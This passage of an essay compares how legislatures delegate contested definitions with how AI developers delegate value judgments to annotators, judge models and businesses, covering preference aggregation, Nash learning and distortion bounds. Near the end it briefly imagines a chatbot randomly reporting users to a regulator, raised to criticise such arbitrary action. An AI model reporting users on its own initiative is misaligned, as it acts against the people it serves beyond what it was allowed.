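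A developer could apply the Australian rule to contested principles, letting each lapse after, say, two years unless named people readopt it and give reasons. It would have to choose the reversion point carefully. If a rule against helping to build biological weapons lapsed because a committee missed a meeting, almost everyone would be worse off, so that rule should stay until someone repeals it. For the warning on game plots, the reversion point could be asking users what they want.

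## Who should fill in the definitions left open?

When a sunset clause expires, the dispute goes back to the legislature. A legislature that delegates a definition instead names someone else to settle the dispute, which it doesn't do when it only leaves words vague. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define "substantial safety hazard", but it put "strong inference" into the 1995 securities act without choosing whose reading would count.

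Many statutes fall between these two. Congress often gives an agency a general power to make rules without mentioning the word that people later dispute. Gluck and Bressman found that 88% of the congressional staff they surveyed treat a grant of rulemaking power as a signal that Congress wants the agency to fill gaps. The Supreme Court had adopted a similar test in *Mead* (2001), which matched how the staff draft even though most of them did not know it as a legal rule.

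Congress can also leave a definition to judges. It named no agency to interpret the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and expected the courts to work out the details from older decisions.

### Agency or court?

Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, writes that a legislator choosing between an agency and a court might consider who knows more, who shares her views, who will take the blame, and how much the decisions will vary. His own model is about the last of these.

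Agency decisions tend to be consistent across issues but change over time, because a new president can change an agency's policy on many questions at once. Judges are harder to coordinate, so they may side with the president on one question and against her on the next, but they usually stick to their earlier rulings, so court decisions tend to last.

Stephenson writes x(n, t) for the legislator's dissatisfaction with the answer to question n in period t. Leaving out a term for the cost of inconsistency, she wants to minimise

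average of [sum over n and t of αⁿ × δᵗ × x(n, t)]²

The weights α and δ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the importance of minor questions and distant periods. Squaring the total makes her averse to risk, because a loss of four points counts sixteen times as much as a loss of one.

Suppose each answer has an even chance of losing her one point, and all questions and periods count equally. The agency tosses one coin per presidential term and applies the result to every question, while the court tosses one coin per question and keeps the result permanently.

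| What she cares about | Agency: chance of losing everything | Court: chance of losing everything | Average squared loss, agency | Average squared loss, court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question for four terms | 6% | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Four questions for one term | 50% | 6% | 8 | 5 |

The legislator should therefore prefer an agency for a few questions that will matter for decades, and courts for many questions that will matter only briefly. A sunset clause makes courts more attractive because it removes the later terms in which an agency might change its interpretation.

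The cost of inconsistency can reverse these choices. If people have to make large investments they can't undo, a rule that changes with each president is expensive, which favours courts. If firms sell the same product everywhere, rules that vary by place are expensive, which favours agencies.

Stephenson does not test this theory on real statutes, but he cites some evidence for its assumptions. The Supreme Court overturned about 50 of its own interpretations of statutes between 1961 and 1987, fewer than two a year, while federal appeals courts decided 24 cases about revised agency interpretations in 1995 alone. Those counts measure different things, but they are consistent with his assumptions.

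The model also suggests how delegation could help opponents agree on a bill. If two parties each expect to hold the presidency about half the time, both can vote to let an agency decide, because each expects a turn at directing it.

### The "waters of the United States"

The Clean Water Act of 1972 protects "navigable waters", which Congress defined as "the waters of the United States" without defining that phrase. The phrase determines, among other things, where federal permit rules apply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers administer the Act. According to EPA's *About Waters of the United States*, they have defined the phrase by regulation since the 1970s, and the Supreme Court has ruled on it four times.

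| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Supreme Court | Deferred to the Corps, which covered wetlands next to navigable waters |
| 2001 | Supreme Court, 5–4 | Isolated waters do not count merely because migratory birds use them |
| 2006 | Supreme Court, no majority | Two rival tests |
| 2015 | Obama administration | The broadest of three new rules |
| 2020 | First Trump administration | The narrowest of the three |
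| January 2023 | Biden administration | A rule in between |
| May 2023 | Supreme Court, 5–4 on the test | Narrower than every earlier regulation |
| November 2025 | Second Trump administration | A proposal for another new rule |

The 2006 case *Rapanos* caused much of the later trouble. Four justices wanted to cover only "relatively permanent" bodies of water and wetlands with a continuous surface connection to them. Justice Kennedy, writing alone, would have covered any wetland with a "significant nexus" to navigable waters, meaning a significant effect on their condition. The agencies decided to cover waters that passed either test. The Congressional Research Service's *Waters of the United States (WOTUS)* (2025) notes that the agencies later admitted their guidance did not produce timely or predictable decisions.

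Each of the three new rules led to lawsuits. Courts blocked the 2015 rule in some states, and a judge in Arizona threw out the 2020 rule. The 2023 rule, in amended form, now applies in 24 states. In the other 26, the agencies use the pre-2015 regulations, adjusted to fit the Supreme Court's latest decision.

That decision was *Sackett v. EPA* (2023). Michael and Chantell Sackett wanted to build a house near a lake in Idaho, and the EPA had concluded that their land contained protected wetlands. All nine justices rejected the "significant nexus" test that the lower court had used against the couple, but only five agreed to replace it with the "relatively permanent" test. Those five objected to the old test partly because landowners who guessed wrong about whether the law covered their property could face criminal penalties. They also held that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language"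 to shift power over land from the states to the federal government.

*Sackett* left the agencies with a smaller definition to fill in. In March 2025 they told their staff that a "continuous surface connection" means the wetland touches the other water. In November they proposed a new rule, which drew more than 220,000 comments. In September 2026 they asked for comments on further alternatives. The Associated Press' *EPA seeks more public comments as it struggles to devise water rule* (2026) calls this step highly unusual. That comment period closed on October 9, according to EPA's *Updated Definition of Waters of the United States* (2025), and the agencies have not settled on a final rule.

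EPA administrator Lee Zeldin says he wants a "durable" definition. The Biden administration wanted the same for its rule, which lasted about two months before *Sackett* invalidated parts of it. Jon Devine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argues that the new proposal would remove nearly all federal protection for freshwater wetlands. Zeldin replies that states and tribes can still regulate whatever the federal government gives up.

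The agencies behaved much as Stephenson's model predicts, changing the definition each time the White House changed parties. The courts were less stable than the model assumes, at least until five justices agreed. Part of the dispute is factual, such as whether a particular marsh keeps a river clean, but new facts about marshes don't easily explain the repeated reversals. The parties disagree about how much a landowner should give up for cleaner water, and Congress has left that conflict over values to its delegates for more than fifty years.

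### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under *Chevron*, judges presumed that Congress meant the agency in charge to interpret an ambiguous phrase. Congress could therefore delegate a definition without saying so, and a new administration could replace the old reading with any other reasonable one.

*Loper Bright* (2024) began with a dispute over whether a federal agency could make herring boat owners pay for the observers they had to carry. The Supreme Court used the case to end the *Chevron* presumption. If judges now find that a statute gives an agency discretion, they check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The Court also left in place earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron*.

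Congress can therefore still explicitly let an agency define a term such as "substantial safety hazard", but courts now interpret an open phrase if the statute doesn't say who should define it. In Stephenson's terms, Congress gets interpretations that last longer and depend more on which judges hear which question. A legislator who wants each new administration to be able to reinterpret a phrase has to write that into the statute.

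The hard cases will be statutes that grant a general rulemaking power but leave a term undefined. Most staff apparently think such a power signals delegation, but judges do not have to agree. In the litigation over the 2023 waters rule, Texas and Idaho argue that Congress never authorised the agencies to decide how far their own authority extends.

### Does delegation let legislators off too easily?

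In *Power Without Responsibility* (1993), the legal scholar David Schoenbrod argues that legislators who made the rules themselves would have to answer both for the hazards they left in place and for the burdens they imposed. Delegation lets them avoid this. A member of Congress can take credit for clean water and then blame the EPA when a constituent can't build a house.

Critics of delegation often want courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional limit on how much lawmaking power a legislature can hand over. The US Supreme Court used it briefly against New Deal programmes in the 1930s and then retreated, but several current justices have shown interest in reviving it. The critics hope that Congress would make the hard choices itself if it could no longer pass them on.

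A dispute over evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic gives some reason for doubt. In June 2021, Justice Kavanaugh warned that the government's ban on evictions could not continue past July without a new statute. Congress failed to pass one, and its leaders asked the White House to extend the ban anyway. The Supreme Court then struck down the extension, and Congress still did not pass a statute.

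Walters and Ash (2023), in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?*, tested the idea more broadly in the American states, whose courts have their own versions of the doctrine. They used all the laws that state legislatures passed and all the state supreme court decisions on delegation to examine whether legislatures delegated less after courts enforced the limit. By some measures they did, but the effect was small. By the best estimate, these decisions explain about 1.5% of the variation in delegation. The figure may not apply to Congress, which differs from state legislatures, but it suggests that other factors affect delegation far more.

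Walters and Ash also found signs that enforcement can lead to vaguer wording, including language that expresses a wish without requiring anything. That would weaken accountability. Voters unhappy with a delegated definition at least know which agency wrote it. If legislators respond to the courts by not naming anyone, the definition is still missing and it becomes harder to find out who is responsible for supplying it.

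Defenders of delegation usually answer Schoenbrod that legislators can't study every wetland or nuclear component, while an agency can hire experts who do. Stephenson accepts this argument only in part, because agencies sometimes fall short even on technical matters and many of their decisions "ultimately come down to value choices". Hydrologists' expertise is a good reason to let them work out which marshes feed which rivers, but it doesn't give them a better claim than anyone else to decide what a marsh is worth to its owners.

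### The delegates in AI training

AI developers delegate definitions too, though they often don't call it delegation. Somebody writes guidelines that annotators apply, and judge models apply the specification. Businesses and users can then adjust the finished model.

In one of the clearest cases of delegation, Anthropic largely let the annotators for an early dataset of human preferences use their own intuitions to define "helpfulness" and "harmfulness". It hoped that a large, varied set of judgments would be about as useful as a smaller set it had checked more carefully. OpenAI took more control in an early project, where one of its four criteria for choosing annotators was how well they agreed with its own researchers.

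OpenAI's approach follows what political scientists call the ally principle, which holds that legislators prefer to delegate to people who share their views. Choosing annotators this way reduces the risk that they will do something the developer dislikes. It also makes their agreement weak evidence of what a wider public would accept, since the developer selected them partly for agreeing.

Stephenson's comparison partly applies to AI training. A dataset of human judgments resembles a court system, because many people decide separate questions and the results stay in place until someone replaces the data. A judge model is more like an agency, because one decider handles every question and the developer can change all its leanings at once by switching to a newer model. A group with unusual views might reasonably fear the judge model more, since the group could lose on every question at once.

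### Measuring how delegates use their discretion

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much annotators decide for themselves. In one of their examples, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An annotator might want the model to be accurate, to refer the user to a doctor, or to avoid causing alarm. All three are good principles, but which answer is chosen depends on how the annotator ranks them.

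The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge, for each pair of answers and each principle, which answer fitted better or whether there was no clear difference. This sorts the pairs into three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either.

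An annotator has no legitimate discretion where the principles agree, so Buyl and colleagues define arbitrariness as

arbitrariness = choices against the consensus / all choices on consensus pairs

When two principles conflict, they count how often the annotator sides with one over the other. They turn these counts into a priority score for each principle, using the formula that the Bradley–Terry model applies to answers. For example, if "avoid racism and sexism" won 80% of its conflicts with "be helpful", that result alone would put its score ahead by ln(80/20), or about 1.4. They compare two deciders by the share of pairs of principles that the two rank in opposite orders.

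They applied this to two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. The principles conflicted on only 15% to 20% of pairs. The table shows how often each of several deciders went against a consensus and how far its ranking differed from the human annotators'.

| Decider | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, Peking data | Ranking difference, Anthropic data | Ranking difference, Peking data |
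|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 29% | 14% | – | – |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 | 22% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Llama-3 before RLHF | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
| Llama-3 after RLHF | 67% | 50% | 71% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 7% | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | Under 1% | Under 1% | 35% | 25% |

Human annotators rejected the answer favoured by the consensus in more than a quarter of the cases in Anthropic's data. Buyl and colleagues see this as a worrying lack of principle and compare current alignment to a kangaroo court. That seems too harsh, because neither dataset came with a complete list of principles. The researchers took the 21 they used from elsewhere, so the annotators were departing from rules that nobody had given them. Some annotators may have been careless, and others may have considered something missing from the list.

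GPT-4o's near-perfect score means little because GPT-4o also decided what the consensus was. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that judging whether an answer fits even one principle can require discretion.

The reward model learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but after RLHF with such a reward model, Llama-3 ranked the principles no more like the annotators than it had before. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of all pairs, and the trained model did no better than that on the Peking data and worse on Anthropic's. The researchers measured this by asking the model which of two answers it preferred, which may not match what it would write. Still, a developer can't assume that a delegate's decisions reach the finished model just because the reward model has learned them.

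The annotators and the models also had different priorities. In Anthropic's data, annotators put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty near the top, and helpfulness and free speech near the bottom, partly because Anthropic collected the data to reduce harm. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 mostly gave top priority to democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views, a ranking that no human delegate chose for these datasets.

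### Letting businesses and users decide

Some terms don't need a single definition. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both contain defaults, behaviours a model follows unless someone with enough authority changes them. The developer sets the outer limits. A business that builds a product on the model can adjust the defaults within those limits, and users can adjust them further within the limits the business sets.

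A developer could use the word "appropriate" in a rule about violent fiction and let each company using the model define the word. A children's homework site could define it strictly and a publisher of crime novels loosely, but neither could unlock instructions for a weapon of mass destruction. The developer then wouldn't have to find one definition that suits both parents and novelists.

Zeldin's argument for leaving wetlands to states and tribes has the same structure and the same weakness. Pollution can cross a state border, just as a business's settings can affect people who never chose them.

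It can also leave people unsure which rules apply to them. A landowner can look up whether their state is one of the 24 or the 26, but a user who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the developer, the business or the model's own reading of a rule, because the business may keep its instructions to the model confidential. Anthropic's constitution mitigates this by asking Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere.

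### Deciding by precedent

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends that humans decide particular cases, and these decisions could serve as precedents that keep delegates consistent. In a simple version, a panel would decide a disputed case and record its answer and reasons. For each new case, a judge model would look up the most similar old ones and either follow them or explain why the new case differs.

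Suppose a panel decides that a model may describe medieval torture to a student without condemning it. A second student then asks for the best arguments medieval judges gave in its favour. Both requests are about history, which suggests treating them the same way, but the second asks for a defence of torture. Somebody still has to decide which similarity matters, but unlike in an ordinary comparison, the panel's reasons are available and a critic can point to them.

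The evidence that this would work is indirect. Berlin and Swanda's long definitions included both worked examples and exclusions, and their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Precedent also makes mistakes last. Courts limit the damage by deciding cases slowly, one at a time, and by having higher courts correct lower ones. Buyl and colleagues point out that a model, once deployed, can immediately repeat one questionable judgment across millions of conversations. A developer that adopts precedent would therefore need a way to overrule old cases and find the training data based on them.

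### The safeguards around a delegate

American law surrounds its delegates with procedures that AI training mostly lacks.

| Safeguard | Federal agency | Court | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The agency explains its rule in the Federal Register | Judges write opinions | Annotators often just click, and developers rarely publish judge models' reasoning |
| Public comment | The law usually requires it | Outsiders can ask to file briefs | OpenAI invites comments on its Model Spec, but the public can't comment on individual judgments |
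| Appeal | Opponents can sue | The loser can ask a higher court | Nobody can appeal an annotator's choice or a judge model's verdict |
| Record of intent | Statute, committee reports and debates | The same, plus earlier rulings | Some developers publish a specification, but few publish their annotator guidelines |
| Override | Congress can pass a new law | Congress can pass a new law, except on constitutional questions | The developer can replace the delegate or retrain the model |

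Agencies do not always follow the procedures the table lists for them. The EPA and the Army issued the August 2023 amendment to the waters rule without first asking for comments, but opponents can challenge that in court, and they are doing so.

The developer has more power than Congress only in its ability to override an interpretation. Congress needs a new majority, and usually a president's signature, to correct an agency, so a reading that most members dislike can survive for years. A developer that dislikes its judge model's verdicts can switch to another judge before the next training run. This makes errors easier to fix if the developer regards them as errors, but it doesn't help people who think the developer's own reading is wrong.

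Under American law, a landowner can also ask the Corps for a written decision on whether a piece of land contains protected waters. That decision normally stays valid until its expiry date, even if a new administration changes the definition. A business that depends on how a model interprets "appropriate" has no such assurance when the developer updates the model. The developer could offer one by listing test cases and promising to preserve the model's answers to them for a fixed period.

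### Delegated definitions and the four questions

Leaving a definition open is meant to assign disputed cases to a chosen decision-maker. In AI training, it does this well only when the developer deliberately chooses who will decide. A business that adjusts a default knows it has made a choice, but an annotator who clicks on one of two answers may not know that the click helps define "harmful" for millions of people.

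Whether the model's behaviour changes predictably depends on where the delegate acts. Anyone with access to a setting can change it and compare the model's answers. Annotators' decisions, however, pass through a reward model and then RLHF, and the Llama-3 results suggest that these steps can lose much of what the annotators decided.

The measures that Buyl and colleagues propose would improve the record, and the researchers want developers to publish them alongside each model. But as the researchers used them, the measures treat all the annotators of a dataset as one person, so like a reward model's scores, they can't distinguish a shared leaning from a value conflict. To do that, a developer would have to keep each annotator's choices separate.

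In the waters case, the losing side has reopened the definition again and again through elections, lawsuits and comments. The drawback is that landowners have lived under one definition after another and still don't know what the next will be. Users of an AI model can change the defaults a business leaves open to them, but they have no say in who wrote the annotator guidelines or which judge model the developer used, and they usually can't find out.

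## Is it better to trade, randomise or show several answers?

Vague wording, exceptions, expiry dates and delegated definitions deal with one dispute at a time. Legislators can also settle two disputes together by trading votes. A member votes for a measure she mildly dislikes in return for a colleague's vote for one she badly wants.

Annotators can't trade, because they never meet. But a model can give different answers at random or present several views in one answer, two options that legislatures seldom use.

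### When a trade helps and when it hurts

Suppose a legislature has three equal groups, from farming, fishing and mining districts. One measure benefits the farming group by 5 points and harms each of the others by 2. Another benefits the fishing group by 5 and harms each of the others by 2. Each measure would fail by two groups to one if the groups voted only on its merits. If the farming and fishing groups agree to vote for both measures, both pass.

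| Cost of a measure to each group it hurts | Farming | Fishing | Mining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −6 | −2 |

At a cost of 2, the trade corrects a fault in majority voting, which gives a mild dislike the same weight as a strong wish. At a cost of 3, the farming and fishing groups still gain, so they trade even though the three groups together lose.

William Riker and Steven Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that a series of such deals can leave everybody worse off. If the loss stays at 3 and there are six measures, two for each group, then every pair of groups can make one trade. Each group gains 2 points from each of its own two trades and loses 6 from the trade between the other two, so all three end up 2 points worse off. A pair can't fix this by calling off its own trade, because both groups would then lose another 2 points.

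If the harm were 2 points, the same six measures would leave every group 2 points better off. So the value of trading depends on how much each deal harms people outside it, whom the traders have no reason to consult.

A developer who knew these numbers could do better than the traders. Each measure adds 1 point to the total when the loss is 2 and subtracts 1 when it is 3, so the developer would adopt all the measures in the first case and none in the second. This is a good argument for using a formula instead of a bargain, but the developer first has to find out how much each group cares.

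### What one comparison cannot show

The video game example showed that comparisons don't reveal how much people care. With one anonymous comparison per person, a developer can't even tell a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is bitterly and evenly split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which extra questions would separate such cases. Three populations can produce the same even split:

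| Population | How often two people disagree | How often one person disagrees with herself when asked again | Share who would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans one way or the other at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form demands one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people again shows whether a split is firm, and letting them abstain shows whether they lack a preference. The developer ought to average out noise, personalise the model where the split is firm, and ask better questions where people have no preference. When Saravanan and colleagues simulated the choice between these responses, a rule that used only ordinary comparisons did little better than chance, while a rule that also used repeats and abstentions reliably chose correctly.

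Repeated comparisons show that a split lasts, but not how strongly people feel about it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, developers can't learn even the population's average strength of feeling from anonymous comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of choosing an answer rises more slowly as the preference for it grows, so an extreme preference raises the answer's vote share only slightly more than a strong one.

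Two comparisons per person can reveal much more than one if preferences have enough structure. Suppose people in one town care only about frankness, and half want frank answers while half want tactful ones. People in another town care only about jokes, and half want them while half don't. Any comparison between answers that differ in both frankness and jokes splits 50 to 50 in both towns.

Now each person makes two comparisons. The franker answer is funnier in one and less funny in the other. People in the first town pick the franker answer both times or neither time, while people in the second town pick it exactly once.

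*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) generalises this. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the developer can find pairs of answers that differ in any chosen direction. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest total utility, but not to show how unequally people share that utility. The developer can recover the whole distribution of preferences from two comparisons per person, or from a single graded comparison in which people respond only if they strongly prefer one answer.

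The proof also gives everyone's weights the same overall size, so a developer could learn that someone cares more about frankness than about jokes, but not that she cares more about everything than her neighbour does. Vote trading has a similar limit, because every legislator has one vote on each measure however much she cares about politics.

Another possibility is to ask people to pick the best of three answers. Suppose readers compare two harsh reviews of a short story and one kind one, and every pair splits 50 to 50. The kind review wins half of the three-way choices if the harsh ones appeal to the same readers, but only a third if each review's appeal is unrelated to that of the others. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise choices can't recover such correlations and that best-of-three choices can, provided that utilities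 follow a normal distribution. The paper's method also improved predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets.

Some developers already collect this kind of information but then lose it. Annotators in the OpenAI procedure described earlier rank several answers at once, but Halpern and colleagues note that developers often break rankings into separate pairs. They also cite work that treats how long an annotator takes to choose as a clue to how strongly she feels.

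It would be harder to get annotators to report the strength of their preferences honestly. An annotator who learns that strong preferences count for more has a reason to claim them about everything, whereas a legislator who does this soon runs out of votes to trade. A developer could impose a similar limit by giving each annotator a fixed number of points to spread across many comparisons, although annotators judging isolated pairs of answers still couldn't use their points to get concessions from each other.

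### Should the highest total win?

Knowing how much people care doesn't settle how to use that information. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Total welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities, is the same for both.

Nash welfare multiplies the utilities instead. For one person from each half, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 for the first answer and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favours the equal outcome. The half that prefers the second answer would have to get 4 from it for the products to match, which would raise that answer's average utility to 2.5. Here too, a single comparison per person produces a 50 to 50 split, so a developer would need the richer questions to use Nash welfare.

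One drawback of multiplying scores is that the result depends on where the scale begins. Suppose the first trade gives two groups in the legislature 3 points each and takes 4 from the third. If each group starts with 10 points, the product rises from 1,000 to 13 × 13 × 6 = 1,014, so the trade slightly increases Nash welfare. If each group starts with 5, the product falls from 125 to 8 × 8 × 1 = 64, so the same trade reduces Nash welfare.

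The natural starting point in a negotiation is what each side would have without a deal. Measured against that, the mining group loses from the trade and would veto it if it could. Annotators' comparisons don't include a starting point, so a developer who trains on Nash welfare has to choose one. That choice determines how much protection the people who lose most will get.

### Randomising over a cycle

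Total welfare and Nash welfare are both calculated from utilities. Another family of methods uses only pairwise majorities and randomises when they conflict.

Suppose people want a eulogy for a colleague. 40% rank solemn over warm over funny, 35% rank warm over funny over solemn, and 25% rank funny over solemn over warm. Solemn then beats warm by 65% to 35%, warm beats funny by 75% to 25%, and funny beats solemn by 60% to 40%. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which each person has a consistent ranking but, for any fixed choice, a majority would prefer something else.

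A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no rival beats a random draw from the lottery on average. Write p(y) for the probability of answer y and P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z. Then for every rival z,

sum over y of p(y) × [P(y, z) − P(z, y)] ≥ 0

In the example, the lottery picks the solemn answer 50% of the time, the warm one 20% and the funny one 30%. Solemn leads warm by 30 points and funny trails warm by 50, so the lottery's average margin against a rival that is always warm is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0, a tie.

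| Eulogy | People who rank it first | Borda score | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solemn | 40% | 0.525 | 50% |
| Warm | 35% | 0.550 | 20% |
| Funny | 25% | 0.425 | 30% |

The warm eulogy wins under the Borda rule, which standard preference training approximates, but the lottery picks it least often. The lottery's probabilities also do not match the answers' shares of first choices.

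Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole policy. Engineers train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, without scoring either answer separately. They then train the policy against versions of itself, shifting probability towards the answers that the preference model predicts people would prefer. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no rival policy beats on average. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies.

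The video game example has no cycle. The answer without a warning beats each alternative by 55 to 45, so the maximal lottery always selects it. Adding a misspelt copy of the answer that has the warning doesn't change this, though it changed the winner under standard training. Halpern and colleagues caution that, in general, lotteries are safe only against exact copies, so near-copies can still shift the result.

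Nash learning therefore does little for the 45 annotators who wanted the warning. Kim and colleagues point out that when two answers nearly tie, Nash learning gives the slight favourite all the probability, just as RLHF does without its penalty. A random dictatorship would treat a minority better, because it picks one person at random each time and gives that person's favourite answer, so 45% of users would see the warning.

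However, a random dictatorship needs everyone's first choice, which pairwise shares don't reveal. Kim and colleagues approximate one by working out which populations could have produced the observed shares, then guaranteeing each group's favourite answer a probability of at least some fraction of that group's size.

### How much the average user can lose

There is also a case for Nash learning that doesn't depend on cycles. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a method can fall short if the developer wants only a high average utility. They define its distortion as the worst case of

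best average utility any allowed policy could achieve / average utility the method achieves

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user chooses y over z with probability σ(η × (u(y) − u(z))), where η measures how reliably users choose what they like better.

An example with η = 5 shows where the loss comes from. About 20% of users get 1 point from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 points from each of the others. The first group chooses the special answer almost every time and the second leans only slightly against it, so every comparison splits 50 to 50. Averaged over all users, the special answer is worth 0.20 points and each of the others 0.08. A developer with one comparison per user can only guess which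 answer is special, and will usually guess wrong if there are many answers.

Using examples of this kind, Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. Standard RLHF without the penalty has a proven ceiling equal to the square of the bound, and its worst case is at least about η when η is large.

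| η | Chance of choosing an answer that is better by a full point | Distortion of Nash learning | Ceiling for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. People with a weak preference pick the other answer by mistake more often than people with a strong one, so mistakes help show how strong preferences are. If nobody ever makes a mistake, choices show only which answer people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

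Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't help on its own. A method could use the pattern in one person's choices to find the special answer, but RLHF and Nash learning don't track which choices came from the same person, so the lower bound still applies to them.

With the penalty included, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, nearly every comparison involves one popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The penalty stops training from making that answer common, so the policy has to choose between two others. Their scores depend on how each did against the popular answer, and a tiny, intense minority can raise the worse one's score above the better one's.

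*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, which shares an author with the original paper, finds that the exponential loss in standard training comes from comparing one set of answers and then choosing from another. If the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A developer who draws comparisons from the model it is about to train therefore has less reason to switch to Nash learning than the exponential result suggests.

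Giving different groups different lotteries can reduce the loss further. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the Nash learning guarantee to every group in a list, even when the groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. For the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires knowing each user's groups, which brings back the problems of personalisation.

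Distortion measures only averages, so a policy with a distortion of 1 would make the vote trade at a cost of 2, which raises the average even though the mining group loses 4 points.

### Dworkin's objection to splitting the difference

Legislators could settle a moral dispute almost by lottery. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a parliament divided over abortion that bans it for women born in even years and permits it for women born in odd years. He calls this a checkerboard law.

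Most people reject this split at once, but it is surprisingly hard to explain what is wrong with it. Each camp gets part of what it wants and should prefer that to losing outright. People who think abortion is a grave wrong would see fewer abortions than under a permissive law, and people who think a ban is a grave wrong would see fewer women subject to one. The split even seems fair, since both camps influence the result.

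Dworkin explains this by a value he calls integrity, which requires a government to act towards all its citizens on one coherent set of principles. Any reason this parliament could give a woman born in 1990 for the ban would also count against its treatment of a woman born in 1991.

He accepts arbitrary lines when no matter of principle is at stake. For example, a city may ban parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days. He also accepts an exception to a moral rule if some principle supports it. The exemption for religious employers probably passes this test, because religious freedom is a reason to exempt a church but not a car factory, though Mayson might have disputed that it applied to a gymnasium.

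One reply is that ordinary fairness explains the reaction without a separate value of integrity. The woman born in 1990 has a complaint because the law treats her worse than someone in the same position. If that is right, the objection applies to fewer compromises. It would not apply to a law that allowed abortion until a certain week, because that law would treat all women by the same rule, even if legislators picked the week by haggling and no single principle explains it.

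In *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, Marmor argues that in a society with many conflicting values, where people with different convictions share power, there is little reason to want laws to form a coherent whole. Vote trading does produce laws that don't fit together. For example, no principle connects the farming measure with the fishing measure, but few people would call the pair an outrage.

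Defenders of lotteries also reply that hospitals and schools sometimes use chance to allocate something they can't divide, and that many people find this fair. But those lotteries depend on agreement that the candidates have equal claims. In the abortion dispute, people disagree about what claims anyone has, so the comparison seems weak.

### Does the objection reach a chatbot?

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so two users who ask the same question rarely get identical answers. For most requests this is harmless or even welcome. A user who asks for a eulogy has no principled complaint if someone else gets a funnier one. Halpern and colleagues note that drawing from a mixture of policies keeps a model from recycling the same few answers, which is especially useful in creative work.

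Dworkin's argument is also about governments, which can force people to obey. A company that runs a chatbot can't, and a user who dislikes an answer can ask again or go elsewhere. The objection therefore applies most clearly when the model's choice does something to a person that she can't undo. For example, a model might randomly report to the regulator 60% of users who, like the one discussed earlier, want help faking a clinical trial, and only refuse to help the rest. The company couldn't justify to a reported user why she was picked.

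Moral advice lies between these cases. Suppose a model picks its answer at random, in proportion to public opinion, and tells one user that eating meat is wrong and another that it is fine. It forces neither of them to do anything, but each may mistake the answer for the model's settled view. That seems mainly a problem of honesty, and adding a sentence that says opinions differ would largely fix it. Giving millions of people the same answer to a contested question has a different drawback, since one side's view then prevails completely.

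Randomising refusals also has a practical flaw, because users can try again. If a model refuses a disputed request 45% of the time, a user who tries three times in fresh conversations gets help with probability 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. The cautious camp then gets far less than 45% of what it wanted, and the people who keep trying may be the ones it worried about most. A checkerboard law doesn't have this weakness, because people can't change their year of birth.

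### Presenting the range of views

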